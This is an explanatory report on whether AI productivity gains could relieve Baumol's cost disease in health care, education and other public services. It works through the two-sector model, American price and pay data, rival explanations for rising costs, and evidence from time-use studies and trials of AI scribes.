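# Would AI productivity gains relieve the cost disease in health care, education and other public services?

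## The cost disease and the question AI raises

The cost disease, or Baumol effect, is the rise in the relative cost of a service whose productivity (output per hour of work) grows more slowly than the economy's. A teacher teaches about as many pupils per hour as a generation ago, but teachers' wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere, so a year of schooling becomes more expensive relative to goods such as cars. This affects governments more than most buyers because taxes in rich countries pay for much of the health care, schooling and social care.

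Liu (2025), in *Can AI reduce the price of healthcare?*, asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) could ease or even solve the cost disease in medicine, and cited an estimate that existing AI tools could cut American health spending by 5 to 10 per cent within five years. But IPPR Scotland, a think tank commenting on the Scottish government's 2026–27 budget plans, called it irresponsible to plan public finances around large and sustained productivity gains in public services.

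The idea of the cost disease dates from the mid-1960s, when William Baumol and William Bowen, two Princeton economists, tried to explain why theatres, orchestras and opera companies were always short of money. The cause was mainly technical, and bungling managers and overpriced stars were a side issue, as Time magazine reported. A 45-minute Schubert quartet takes four players three hours of human work in total, and nobody had found a way to perform it live with much less, Baumol and Bowen observed in a passage that New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)* reprints. Meanwhile, Baumol and Bowen's *Performing Arts* (1966) reports that output per hour in the economy as a whole had grown by roughly 2 per cent a year for half a century.

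Progress in factories can make concerts more expensive through its effect on pay. In *Health Care as a Handicraft Industry*, a lecture to health economists, Baumol (1995) returned to the book's comparison of car workers with musicians playing Haydn quartets. Car workers produce 4 per cent more per hour each year and get 4 per cent more pay, so the labour cost of a car stays the same. The musicians produce no more than before, so any pay rise makes each performance more expensive, even without greed or waste. If their pay also rises by 4 per cent a year, each performance costs 4 per cent more every year, and if they settle for 2 per cent, it still costs 2 per cent more.

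### The two-sector model

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, extended the quartet example to a model of a whole economy. It has a progressive sector, where output per worker grows fast, and a stagnant sector, where it grows slowly or not at all. An activity's sector depends on the role labour plays in it. People who buy an air conditioner don't know or care how many hours of labour went into it, so its maker can keep cutting them. In teaching, the teacher's hours are a large part of what people pay for, and they judge a school partly by its class sizes. Baumol acknowledged that the distinction between the sectors was a matter of degree, since the jet aeroplane raised the output of a professor who flew from New York to California to lecture.

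The model starts from two production rules:

- service output = *a* × hours worked in the service
- goods output = *b* × hours worked making goods

Here *a* and *b* are the productivity of an hour's work in each sector. The same hourly wage, *w*, rules in both, because workers can change jobs and an employer who falls far behind loses them. Leaving aside all costs other than labour, a unit of the service costs *w/a* and a unit of goods costs *w/b*. Dividing the first by the second gives the relative price of the service:

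(*w/a*) ÷ (*w/b*) = *b/a*

The wage has dropped out, so the speed of wage growth doesn't affect the relative price as long as wages in both sectors rise together. The relative price rises at the growth rate of *b* minus that of *a*, a difference called the productivity gap. In 1967 Baumol held *a* constant for simplicity. Andersen and Kreiner (2016), in *Baumol's cost disease and the sustainability of the welfare state*, let productivity grow in both sectors and got the same result.

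Suppose productivity grows by 2 per cent a year in the progressive sector and by 0.5 per cent in the stagnant one. After 50 years, an hour of work produces 2.69 times as many goods as at the start, but only 1.28 times as much of the service. Wages, measured in goods, have also risen to 2.69 times their initial level. A unit of the service therefore costs 2.69 ÷ 1.28, or about 2.1, times as much relative to goods as it did at the start. With no productivity growth in the service, as in Baumol's original version, the figure would be 2.7, so half a percentage point of annual growth, sustained for 50 years, lowers the relative cost by about a fifth.

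Baumol's argument depends mainly on the assumption that pay in the two sectors moves together in the long run, though it need not be identical. Avoiding the cost disease would require separating the labour market for nurses and teachers from the rest and holding their wages flat, which he thought very unlikely.

### When the service also takes a larger share of spending

When a service becomes more expensive, people may buy less of it, so its share of their spending does not necessarily rise. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch between two goods when their relative price changes. If the elasticity is one, a 10 per cent rise in the service's relative price leads people to cut the quantity they buy, relative to other goods, by just enough to keep spending shares unchanged. If it is below one, they cut back by less, and the service's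 share of spending rises.

The evidence suggests a value below one for public services. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.67 for the European Union, the midpoint of the range of 0.60 to 0.74 that Francois and Keinsley estimated from 17 European countries between 1970 and 2018. The paper puts public administration, defence, education, health and social work together at 18.3 per cent of the EU's value added in 2023. The table starts from that share and runs the 50-year example forward, assuming that total hours of work stay the same and that income affects demand for both products equally.

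| Elasticity of substitution | Service share of spending after 50 years | Quantity of the service (start = 1) | Quantity of goods (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (quantities stay in proportion) | 32% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.67 | 22% | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 18% | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 | 13% | 0.9 | 2.9 |

Baumol expected to see both ends of this table in real life. Grand houses that needed a large staff had almost disappeared as they became more expensive to run, and handmade furniture had become a luxury. But families kept paying for higher education as its cost rose, because people needed a degree to get good jobs. In the model, if a society keeps the outputs of the two sectors in proportion, nearly all workers eventually move into the stagnant sector and the growth rate of the whole economy falls towards zero.

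That ending now looks too gloomy. Valentinyi, Duernecker and Herrendorf (2024), in *Structural Change within the Services Sector and the Future of Cost Disease*, fitted a model to the postwar United States and found that broad categories of services are substitutes, so the slow-growing ones do not take over production. They expect the drag on economic growth to be milder than in the past. Their results are less informative about a particular hospital's costs, which still depend on that hospital's productivity and the wages around it.

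### Why a richer society can pay, and why it might not

In the table's 0.67 row, people end up with more than two and a half times as many goods and about 56 per cent more of the service, even though the service's price relative to goods has doubled. Baumol made this point in 1993 and spent much of his later career on it. Writing in Policy Options about his 2012 book on the cost disease, he recalled a note from the economist Joan Robinson, who said that the real cost of anything is the human labour in it, and that this was falling nearly everywhere, though more slowly in some industries. In the worked example, a unit of the service takes 22 per cent fewer hours after 50 years. It is more expensive only relative to goods, because the hours needed to produce goods have fallen much further.

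Baumol's 1995 lecture illustrates the argument with American figures, in an extrapolation that he expressly did not offer as a forecast. He assumed that the relative prices of health care and education would keep rising at their recent pace until 2040, while the quantities of both grew in step with the rest of the economy. Health care would rise from 12 per cent of national spending in 1990 to more than 35 per cent, and education from under 7 per cent to nearly 30, so together they would take up well over half of GDP. Even so, Americans would have more than 3.5 times as much of everything, including health care and education. That multiple is too high, because the 2 per cent growth rate that Baumol assumed compounds to about 2.7 over fifty years, but even the smaller multiple would be a large gain.

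Baumol thought the crisis lay in politics. Households that buy a service for themselves can shift their spending towards it as they get richer, but when taxes fund the service, somebody first has to win an argument for a larger public sector. In his 1993 essay, which Andersen and Kreiner quote at the head of their paper, Baumol warned that "ever more of gross national product" would have to pass through government hands, with all the problems that brings. In what he called a fiscal illusion, voters see the bill rising, do not connect it with their own rising incomes, and conclude that the country cannot afford the service.

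The illusion can do damage. If a ministry raises a service's budget each year exactly in line with the price of goods, the money in the worked example buys 14 per cent less of the service after ten years and less than half as much after fifty, yet the ministry can fairly claim to have protected the service from inflation. Baumol saw public squalor spreading this way amid private wealth. He so distrusted politicians under pressure to keep taxes down that he preferred a regulated private system for American health care, in which the government would buy cover only for those left without it. Andersen and Kreiner, who proved that a welfare state can stay solvent under Baumol's assumptions, are more hopeful about public finance.

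### What it would mean for AI to relieve it

For a hospital manager, relief probably means a lower relative unit cost. Unit cost is the cost of producing one unit of a service of a given quality, such as one hip operation or a year of schooling for one pupil. AI relieves the cost disease in this sense if unit cost rises more slowly, relative to other prices, than it would have without AI. A finance ministry may care more about whether the budget can cover the services. For patients and parents, relief may mean more service from people, such as more minutes with a nurse or a teacher with time for each child.

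In Baumol's calculation for 2040, a country can afford these services even though their unit costs have not been relieved at all. A school that handed half its lessons to software might lower its unit cost, if the pupils learned as much, while giving them less of a teacher's time. Baumol also noted in Policy Options that if productivity stopped growing everywhere, the gap in productivity growth would close and the cost disease would end, but poverty would be far worse.

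Whether a government can afford its public services also depends on what it has committed to provide. Bastani and colleagues consider two opposite assumptions. Under fixed provision, the government provides the same quantity of services, such as school places, treatments and hours of care, however rich the country becomes. Under demand-responsive provision, it lets services grow as much as people would want at their true cost. Economic growth makes fixed provision far easier to fund than demand-responsive provision, so a claim that AI will rescue the public finances means little unless it is clear which kind of provision is assumed.

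The cost disease is a continuing rise in a service's relative cost, but many of the savings that people expect from AI are one-off reductions. In the worked example, the relative cost rises by about 1.5 per cent a year. Even if all of the 5 to 10 per cent that Liu cites reached unit cost, that rise would cancel a 5 per cent saving in three and a half years and a 10 per cent saving in seven, and the cost would then keep rising. For lasting relief, AI would have to raise the service's productivity growth year after year.

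### Gains inside the service and gains elsewhere

AI that helps nurses or teachers get more done raises *a* in the formula *b/a*, which makes their services relatively cheaper. But AI that writes software or runs warehouses raises *b*, and with it the wages that hospitals and schools must match, so it makes those services relatively more expensive.

In the 50-year example, the relative cost of the service rises by a factor of 2.1 without AI. If AI adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth in the progressive sector alone, the cost rises by a factor of 3.4. If the extra point goes to the service alone, the factor is only 1.3. If both sectors gain a point, it is again 2.1, so the cost disease is just as bad as before, although everyone is richer. To narrow the gap, AI has to raise productivity more in nursing and teaching than in the rest of the economy. *The Smarter State?* (Agrawal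 and Fox, 2026) makes a similar point about American state and local governments, whose savings from AI depend critically on labour-intensive sectors such as schools.

The relative cost of public services may rise even if AI increases the share of automated tasks by the same amount there as in the market sector. Bastani and colleagues add capital to Baumol's model and let AI shift tasks from workers to machines. When that happens in the market sector, production costs fall and competition for workers bids up wages until the saving has gone. Higher wages raise costs more in public services, because pay makes up about 78 per cent of their value added in the EU, against 46 per cent in the private sector. The effect is small, however. With their EU figures, automating a further five percentage points of tasks in each sector raises the relative cost of public services by a little under 1 per cent.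 The result also depends on capital being plentiful, since wages in their model fall if the stock of machines is fixed.

Productivity gains elsewhere still help by raising the incomes that governments tax. If AI raised productivity in the rest of the economy but not in hospitals, hospital care would become more expensive relative to other goods, but the country would be better able to afford it. Whether the public budget improved would depend on how much of the new income governments collected in taxes and how much more care people wanted.

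An analyst or a voter can judge the claim for a particular service in steps. The first is to check that the service has the cost disease, since costs rise for other reasons too. The next steps are to estimate which of its tasks AI can take over, work out how much of the saved time becomes lower cost, and compare the answer with what earlier technologies achieved. The last steps are to allow for extra demand and changes in pay, test whether the budget can cover the resulting cost, and ask whether people would still get care and teaching from other people.

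## Checking whether a service has the cost disease

Services become more expensive for many reasons, but the cost disease has a recognisable pattern. The service's price rises for decades relative to other prices. Its staff's real pay also rises, though no faster than that of similar workers elsewhere, and each of them looks after about as many people as before. If a hospital's costs jump within three years, or its doctors' pay rises faster than lawyers' pay, something else is raising costs, perhaps alongside the cost disease.

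Checking for the pattern takes four sets of figures covering at least a couple of decades: the relative price, pay compared with pay in similar jobs, staff per pupil or patient, and productivity. Pay and staffing fit together by multiplication:

staff cost per user = pay per worker × workers per user

Suppose a school's real staff cost per pupil doubles while the number of staff per pupil rises by a quarter. Real pay per worker has then risen by 60 per cent, because 1.25 × 1.6 = 2. If real pay in similar jobs also rose by 60 per cent, the pay rise fits the cost disease. The cost disease does not explain the extra staff, because hiring them was a choice, and one that may have improved the school.

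### What prices have done

The price pattern is easy to find in the United States. Helland and Tabarrok's *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (2019) tracks inflation-adjusted official price series from 1950 to 2016. The last column below shows each of its figures divided by the one for all consumer goods, which is the relative price in the two-sector model.

| Product | Real price in 2016 (1950 = 100) | Price relative to goods (1950 = 1) |
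|---|---|---|
| College tuition and fees | 586 | 11 |
| Schools | 534 | 10 |
| Health care | over 300 | about 6 |
| Car repair | 175 | 3.3 |
| All services | 157 | 3.0 |
| All goods | 53 | 1 |
| New vehicles | about 50 | 0.9 |
| Home appliances | about 14 | 0.3 |

The real price of cars halved, while car repair, which needs a mechanic's time, became three-quarters more expensive. Childcare is not in the table, but its price also rose much faster than general consumer prices in the United States between 1990 and 2020.

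Helland and Tabarrok found that output per worker in manufacturing grew sixfold between 1950 and 2010 relative to output per worker in health, education and government services. By the formula *b/a*, the relative price of those services should also have risen about sixfold. The relative price of health care rose by close to that amount, but those of schools and colleges rose far more, so the productivity gap is probably not the only reason they became expensive. The comparison is rough because the services figure also includes defence and other government work.

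Tuition is a poor guide to the cost of a college education. At American public colleges, students paid about 50 per cent of the cost in 2000 and nearly 75 per cent in 2015, as taxpayers paid less. That shift would have raised the average student's bill by about half even if the cost of teaching had stayed the same. What the college spends per student is a better starting point for detecting the cost disease.

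### Higher pay or more staff

American public schools spent $2,311 per pupil in 1950 and $12,673 in 2013 (both in 2015 dollars), about 5.5 times as much. Over the same years, spending on instruction per teacher, about nine-tenths of which is pay and benefits, rose 2.6-fold, from $33,875 to $88,626. Instruction's share of school budgets stayed fairly steady, so the remaining factor of about 2.1 came from having more teachers and classroom aides per pupil. Helland and Tabarrok conclude that higher pay was the main cause, but it accounts for a little under three-fifths of the rise on a logarithmic scale, so hiring also mattered a great deal.

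Pay accounts for more of the rise in spending in the later part of the period. Between 1980 and 2007 real spending per pupil doubled, while staff rose from 10 to 12.5 per 100 pupils, so spending per member of staff rose by about 62 per cent. The maths scores of 17-year-olds hardly moved in these decades. That need not mean the money was wasted, as many people think it does. If most of it went on keeping up with pay elsewhere, we should not expect it to have improved results, just as the rising cost of a quartet does not improve its playing. The extra teachers should have brought some benefit, and perhaps they did. Helland and Tabarrok cite work by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, who found that pupils from schools with fewer pupils per teacher earned more as adults.

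Medicine fits the pattern less well. Between 1960 and 2016 the real income of American doctors tripled, while mean income rose by only 50 per cent. Lawyers, dentists and pharmacists roughly doubled theirs. The tripling can be split into three factors:

- 1.5 for the general rise in incomes
- 1.33 for the further rise that other highly trained professionals also got
- 1.5 for the rise that doctors got on top of that

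The number of doctors per person also more than doubled, so the cost of doctors per person rose about sixfold. Helland and Tabarrok attribute the increase in pay to the rising price of skilled labour throughout the economy. That explains the first two factors, since hospitals compete with law firms for clever graduates, but not the last. A premium of 50 per cent over other professionals looks more like the result of a shortage of doctors, or a surge in demand for them, than of Baumol's mechanism. Nurses' incomes also tripled.

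Barbers pose the opposite problem for the theory. A haircut takes about as long as it always has, yet the real incomes of barbers and bus drivers barely rose between 1960 and 2016. Pay in a stagnant service depends on what its workers could earn in other jobs, and for people without a degree that had not risen much. An analyst checking social care should therefore compare care workers' pay with that of shop and warehouse staff rather than with average earnings.

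### Tests across industries and countries

A few case studies could mislead, so economists have looked for the pattern across many industries. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus (2006) used American industry data for 1948 to 2001 and found that technologically stagnant industries had rising relative prices and falling relative output. The 0.67 row in the previous section shows the same combination.

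Helland and Tabarrok repeated the exercise for 139 industries between 1987 and 2016, using total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Prices rose faster in industries where productivity grew more slowly, and they rose fastest where productivity growth was slowest and the largest share of workers had degrees. Helland and Tabarrok also tested whether regulation or market concentration could explain the price changes. An index of federal regulation, built by analysing the text of the regulations, had almost no relationship with price changes. Market concentration had a weak relationship with them, which disappeared when tobacco and petroleum were excluded.

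Measurement error can distort this kind of test. Statisticians usually calculate an industry's real output by dividing its sales by a price index. If the index misses an improvement in quality, it overstates the price rise and understates productivity growth by the same amount. That error alone would produce the pattern the theory predicts, with prices rising faster where productivity grows more slowly. Nordhaus also found this pattern among industries whose output is relatively easy to measure, so measurement error is unlikely to explain all of it. But that check doesn't cover hospitals and schools, whose output is harder to measure.

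For health care, Hartwig (2008), in *What drives health care expenditure?*, proposed a test that needs no health prices at all, and applied it to 19 rich countries. If Baumol was right, he reasoned, health spending should grow faster whenever wages across the economy grow faster than productivity across the economy:

growth of health spending = λ × (wage growth − productivity growth) + other influences

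A λ of one would mean a full Baumol effect, and zero would mean none. Hartwig found evidence for the effect. Celebi, Hartwig and Sandqvist (2024), in *Baumol's Cost Disease in Acute vs. Long-term Care*, repeated the test on 23 countries with data from 1971 to 2019 and got values between 0.65 and 0.80, depending on the method. In a year when real wages grew one percentage point faster than productivity, real health spending per person tended to grow by an extra 0.65 to 0.80 percentage points.

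That correlation is strong, but it is weaker evidence of the cost disease than it looks. As Celebi and colleagues note, once inflation is taken out, the variable in brackets is the growth of the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. In the two-sector model, labour is the only cost, so workers get all the income and the labour share never changes. Hartwig's variable would therefore be zero every year, even if the relative price of the service doubled. In a real country whose labour share ends a decade where it began, the variable sums to zero over the decade, however much health spending has risen. The test does establish that health spending moves with the wage bill, which is one step in Baumol's explanation. The authors say that they are suggesting a causal relationship and have not tested for one.

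Tests of this kind on American data have similar limits. Bates and Santerre (2013), in *Does the U.S. health care sector suffer from Baumol's cost disease?*, applied a version of the method to the 50 states between 1980 and 2009 and found that health costs grew faster when wages outpaced productivity. Their estimated effect looks small, but Celebi and colleagues attribute this mainly to a rescaling of Hartwig's variable, which shrinks the coefficient about tenfold. The estimate therefore cannot be compared directly with Hartwig's.

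In a second paper, *Is the U.S. Private Education Sector Infected by Baumol's Cost Disease?* (2013), the same two economists studied private schools and colleges. A simple regression gave no support for the cost disease. Because pay in education might itself influence pay in the wider economy, they then used only the part of the Baumol variable that could be predicted from the previous year's growth in house prices, and found a positive effect. But rising house prices also make parents richer and perhaps more willing to pay school fees, which could raise teachers' pay without any cost disease.

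A larger problem is that Bates and Santerre measured unit cost by pay per worker. That is correct only if productivity in education never changes, an assumption they took from Baumol. They therefore tested whether teachers' pay follows pay elsewhere, and their result cannot show whether teaching has become more productive.

Support for the cost disease in health care also depends on how researchers handle trends. Two series that both rise for decades will correlate even if they are unrelated. Economists who corrected for this in data from 28 rich countries found little sign of Baumol's mechanism. The industry evidence is stronger than the health spending regressions.

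### Rival explanations

AI can narrow a productivity gap, but it cannot remove licensing rules or government subsidies that raise demand. A forecast of savings from AI will therefore be wrong if it mistakes the cause of rising costs. The table lists the main explanations other than the cost disease, the evidence that would point to each, and what AI could do about it.

| Cause of rising cost | Evidence that would point to it | What AI could do |
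|---|---|---|
| Cost disease | Pay keeps pace with similar jobs and staff per user changes little | Slow the rise, if productivity keeps growing |
| More staff per user | Staffing ratios climb | Save money only if managers accept lower ratios |
| Restricted entry | Pay outruns similar jobs, and costs vary with local rules | Little until the rules change |
| Subsidised demand | Prices rise faster where users pay less of the bill | Little |
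| New treatments | The same operation costs no more, but patients get more and newer ones | Possibly add to the cost |
| Administration | Its share of spending grows | Cut paperwork, mostly as a one-off saving |
| Market power | Nearby sellers charge very different prices for the same thing | Lower costs that sellers may not pass on |

Administration is a poor explanation for rising costs, though it is often blamed for them. Helland and Tabarrok found that its share of spending at American public universities stayed between 15.7 and 17 per cent from 1980 to 2014. Schools employed only about 0.4 principals and administrators per 100 pupils. Medicine has far more paperwork, and an American doctor's office needs 2.2 administrative workers per doctor, about twice the Canadian figure. That helps to explain why American care is expensive, but a high level of administration does not by itself make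 costs rise faster every year.

In a reply on Econlib, an economics website, the economist Bryan Caplan accepted Helland and Tabarrok's facts but rejected their interpretation, because a rule that never changes can still cause rising costs. His example is a rent ceiling of $500 a month, set in 1960 when rents were far lower. The ceiling has no effect at first, but causes a growing shortage as market rents rise past $500. Similarly, a law that reserves a task for doctors adds little to costs when doctors earn only slightly more than nurses, and a lot once they earn much more. Comparing changes in regulation with changes in prices, as Helland and Tabarrok did, would miss this effect.

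Caplan is right about the logic, and it matters for AI. If software let a nurse diagnose a condition as reliably as a doctor, a hospital would save little as long as the law still required a doctor. Such restrictions can be part of why productivity stagnates. But abolishing the rule would mostly bring a one-off saving, after which the cost disease would push costs up again from a lower level.

Caplan also blames subsidies. He thinks prices could easily fall by half or more if patients and students paid the whole bill themselves, and doubts that the Baumol effect accounts for even half of the rise in health and education prices. He gives no measurements for either claim, but he has found a gap in one of Helland and Tabarrok's main arguments. They point out that Americans have bought more schooling and medicine as prices rose, which higher costs alone would not explain. A growing subsidy would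 explain it, because it raises both price and quantity.

A follow-up post on Econlib suggested testing this by comparing prices with the government's share of funding in each industry. Cosmetic surgery allows a small version of that test because patients mostly pay for it themselves. Another contributor to Econlib reported that its price had risen by 32 per cent while consumer prices rose by 47 per cent, a real fall of about 10 per cent. Cosmetic surgeons are expensive and highly trained, so a strong cost disease should have raised the real price of the surgery. But the mix of procedures may have changed, and cosmetic surgery is too unusual a part of medicine to settle the question alone.

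Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. Arnold Kling, in *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered*, favours the explanation that governments subsidise demand and restrict supply, but concedes that national policies would not easily explain why health spending has risen at a similar rate in most developed countries. He adds that patients pay little out of pocket in most of those countries, so their policies may not differ much. But Helland and Tabarrok calculate that as America's income per head grew, each extra 1 per cent of income went with about 2.4 per cent more health spending per person, while a comparison across other rich countries in about 2016 gives 1.4 per cent. Something specific to America has probably raised its health spending, in addition to whatever causes all these countries share.

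Helland and Tabarrok argue that no single explanation based on waste can account for rising costs both in public schools, which face little competition, and in colleges, which compete hard for students. Caplan (2019) replied in *Gratis and Extravagance* that nearly all of these institutions are non-profit, so their managers have equally weak reasons to cut costs.

Market power is easier to detect. Noah Smith (2019) described research that found much higher prices where hospitals had few local competitors. It also found that a leg scan cost 2.5 times as much at one hospital as at another in the same city. Hospitals in the same city hire from the same pool of staff, so the cost disease cannot explain such differences.

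#### New medical technology

In medicine, the most serious rival explanation to the cost disease is new technology. The health economist Joseph Newhouse argued in 1992 that new treatments were the main cause of rising American health spending. He estimated how much of the growth came from ageing, wider insurance, higher incomes and other familiar causes, and attributed most of the large remainder to new medical technology. The weakness of this method is that the remainder contains the effects of everything he failed to measure, including any cost disease he missed.

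Helland and Tabarrok reply that technology usually gets cheaper, and that treating an infection with antibiotics costs little more than bloodletting did, or perhaps less. This doesn't fully answer Newhouse's point. Before surgeons could replace hips, patients lived with the pain instead of having a costlier operation, so hip replacements add to spending even if their price falls every year.

The two explanations predict different costs for a fixed treatment. Under the cost disease, the same operation becomes more expensive relative to goods. If technology is the cause, total spending grows because patients receive more care, and the old operation need not become more expensive. *Baumol's disease and health care inflation*, a University of Alabama dissertation, comes close to testing this by following the cost of episodes of care while holding the procedures constant. It reports little evidence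 that technology is the main cause of American health care inflation.

Technology might also matter more in hospitals than in care homes. A Swiss government commission took that view in 2006, accepting the cost disease only for long-term care. Celebi and colleagues ran Hartwig's test separately on hospitals and long-term care and found the effect in both, but more strongly in long-term care. Given the problems with that test, the ranking is more believable than the exact numbers. It also makes sense, because helping someone wash and dress has changed much less than surgery has.

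The cost disease is hard to distinguish from the effect of rising incomes. *Rising health spending, new medical technology and the Baumol effect*, a study from the Dutch economic institute CPB, links each 1 per cent of productivity growth in the economy to about half a per cent of extra real health spending. Higher productivity raises hospitals' wage bills, as Baumol argued, but it also makes people richer, and they may then want more care.

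### When measured productivity cannot rise

Productivity figures for public services are often worthless as evidence of the cost disease, although productivity should be the most direct evidence. A state school has no sales, so statisticians can't measure its output by dividing revenue by a price index. They traditionally assumed that the value of its output equals the cost of its inputs, such as teachers' hours. Under that assumption, measured output per hour stays the same even if teaching becomes more or less productive.

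Suppose a school uses AI to do its marking and teaches the same pupils equally well with 10 per cent fewer staff hours. Its productivity has risen by about 11 per cent, because 1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11. Statistics that use inputs to measure output would record a 10 per cent fall in output and no change in productivity, and they would also hide a fall in productivity. Whether flat productivity is evidence of the cost disease therefore depends on how the statisticians measured output.

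Britain has gone further than most countries in trying to avoid this problem. Since the late 1990s its Office for National Statistics has counted what health and education services do, and a 2005 review led by the economist Tony Atkinson set out how to allow for quality. For health care, the office adds up treatments and consultations, giving more weight to expensive ones such as heart operations. It then adjusts the total for quality, using evidence such as survival after treatment and waiting times. For schools, it counts pupils, allows for attendance, and adjusts for exam results. It then calculates productivity by dividing output by an index of staff, goods and equipment.

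These adjustments involve judgement. If exams get easier, schools appear more productive. If a hospital prevents an illness, it has one fewer treatment to count. Figures for a single year can also mislead. In 2020 British hospitals cancelled operations and schools closed their buildings while most staff remained on the payroll, so measured productivity collapsed for reasons unrelated to the Baumol effect. Britain's official fiscal forecaster assumes a Baumol effect in health but not in education.

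Better measurement showed that labour productivity in American services grew about as fast after 1995 as in the economy as a whole. In 2003 the economists Jack Triplett and Barry Bosworth announced on this basis that "Baumol's disease" had been cured. The improvement was real, but much of it came from shops, wholesalers and finance, where computers had transformed the work, and much less came from hospitals or schools.

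The category "services" is too broad to show whether a particular service has the cost disease. American statisticians include telecommunications, air travel and car rental in it, although these need little of a worker's time per customer. Helland and Tabarrok found that these three were the only services in the official series whose prices fell substantially. In their data, which run 15 years beyond Triplett and Bosworth's, prices still rose fastest in industries that had slow productivity growth and employed many graduates. Some services had escaped the cost disease, but teaching and nursing largely had not.

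## Which health and care tasks AI can take over

A nurse's or doctor's job is a bundle of tasks, and AI can help with some of them far more than with others. An estimate of the time it could save therefore starts with a list of tasks and multiplies three numbers for each:

time saved = share of hours the task takes × share of cases in which staff use the tool × cut in time per case

Suppose notes take 30 per cent of a doctor's hours, the doctor uses an AI tool for half of all patients, and the tool cuts the time spent on each of those notes by a fifth. The saving is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 3 per cent of the doctor's hours. Even a tool that wrote every note perfectly could save no more than 30 per cent, because the rest of the doctor's hours go to other work.

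Many trials report the average saving across all of a doctor's patients, including those for whom the doctor didn't use the tool. This average already reflects how often the doctor used it, so multiplying by the rate of use again will understate the saving.

### How staff spend their hours

The best source for the first number is a time-and-motion study, in which observers follow people at work and time what they do. Arab, Chhatwal and colleagues (2025), in *Time Allocation in Clinical Training (TACT)*, sent medical students with stopwatches to follow 137 resident doctors (doctors still in postgraduate training) in British hospitals for four hours each. Ivziku, Vollero and colleagues (2026), in *How Is Registered Nursing Time Used?*, covered 177 complete day shifts on Italian hospital wards. For long-term care, Qian, Yu and colleagues (2012), in *The work pattern of personal care workers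 in two Australian nursing homes*, recorded 173 hours of work in 2010. The table adds emergency doctors from a Norwegian study, *How much time do emergency department physicians spend on medication-related tasks?*

| Staff | Records and administration | Diagnosis and planning | Conversation | Hands-on care and treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British resident doctors | 43% | 20–28%, including talks with colleagues | Not timed separately | 18%, including talking to patients |
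| Norwegian emergency doctors | 30% (16% writing, 14% reading) | Not timed separately | 33% | 12% |
| Italian ward nurses | 9% | Not timed separately | About 16% | About 39% |
| Australian care workers | 3% | Not timed separately | 59%, mostly during other tasks | 31% |

The rows do not add up to 100 because they leave out breaks, walking and other work, and because some activities overlap. The British figures are also medians, which need not add up to 100. Diagnosis is the hardest task to time because a doctor does much of it while listening to a patient or reading the record.

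Doctors spend far more of their day on records than care workers do. If software did all the record-keeping and nobody checked it, this would free up to 43 per cent of the resident doctors' time, 9 per cent of the nurses' and 3 per cent of the care workers'. The share also varies among doctors. The most senior trainees in Arab's study spent 38 per cent of their time with patients, about twice as much as the juniors.

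"Hands-on care" also covers very different work in a hospital and in a nursing home. The Italian hospital nurses spent about 16 per cent of their time preparing and giving medicines and only about 4 per cent washing patients. In the nursing homes, direct care was mostly washing, dressing, feeding and moving people, and taking them to the toilet.

Figures from other hospitals can mislead because researchers classify tasks differently. *Nursing Workload and Optimal Staffing in Medical and Surgical Wards* cites studies in which direct care takes anywhere from 20 to 54 per cent of nurses' time, and attributes much of that range to inconsistent definitions. Estimates for documentation vary just as widely. An older American study of 767 nurses, cited by Ivziku and colleagues, put it at 35 per cent, while a Welsh study found 10.6 per cent but counted some paperwork under other headings. A manager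 would get a better estimate by timing a few local shifts than by using a national average.

### Writing the notes

Ambient scribes are the AI tools with the most evidence behind them. They listen to the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the clinical note, which the doctor then checks and signs.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports one of the first randomised trials of AI scribes, run by the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The trial assigned 238 doctors from 14 specialties to use one of two scribes or to work as usual for two months. Doctors with the scribe Nabla cut the time they spent on notes by 9.5 per cent relative to the control group (confidence interval 1.8 to 17.2 per cent). Those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot cut it by 1.7 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

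Doctors used the scribes in only about 30 per cent of visits. If the whole saving from Nabla came from those visits, Nabla cut the time spent on each note by about a third. Wider use might save more, although the doctors had probably picked the visits where a scribe helped most. They also said the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant inaccuracies, so somebody still has to read them.

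A smaller trial at the University of Wisconsin's health system found a larger effect. It gave AI scribes to 66 clinicians in stages over 24 weeks, in random order. Documentation time fell by about 22 minutes a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*.

The largest body of evidence comes from *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), which followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom adopted an AI scribe. Relative to the change among non-adopters, adopters' documentation time fell by 16 minutes (10 per cent) for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, and their total time in the electronic record fell by 13 minutes (3 per cent). Adopters also saw about half a patient more per week.

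Thirteen minutes is a little under 3 per cent of eight hours. But these clinicians also spent about three and a half hours on patient records outside scheduled time for every eight hours with patients, so the saving is roughly 2 per cent of their working hours. Clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes of documentation. Most adopters had volunteered, so less keen colleagues may gain less.

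#### Why other studies report much larger savings

Simulations overstate how much time AI scribes save. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that a scribe cut documentation time by 69 per cent in simulated primary care visits, about seven times the reduction that Rotenstein and colleagues found in real clinics. Simulated patients do not arrive late or bring up a second illness at the end of the visit, and the doctors in a simulation use the tool every time.

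Studies without a control group can also exaggerate the time saved. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a group of 3,442 doctors in which scribe users cut their time in notes from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit. Colleagues without a scribe cut theirs from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes over the same period. More than half of the apparent saving would probably have happened anyway, which leaves about 12 seconds per visit.

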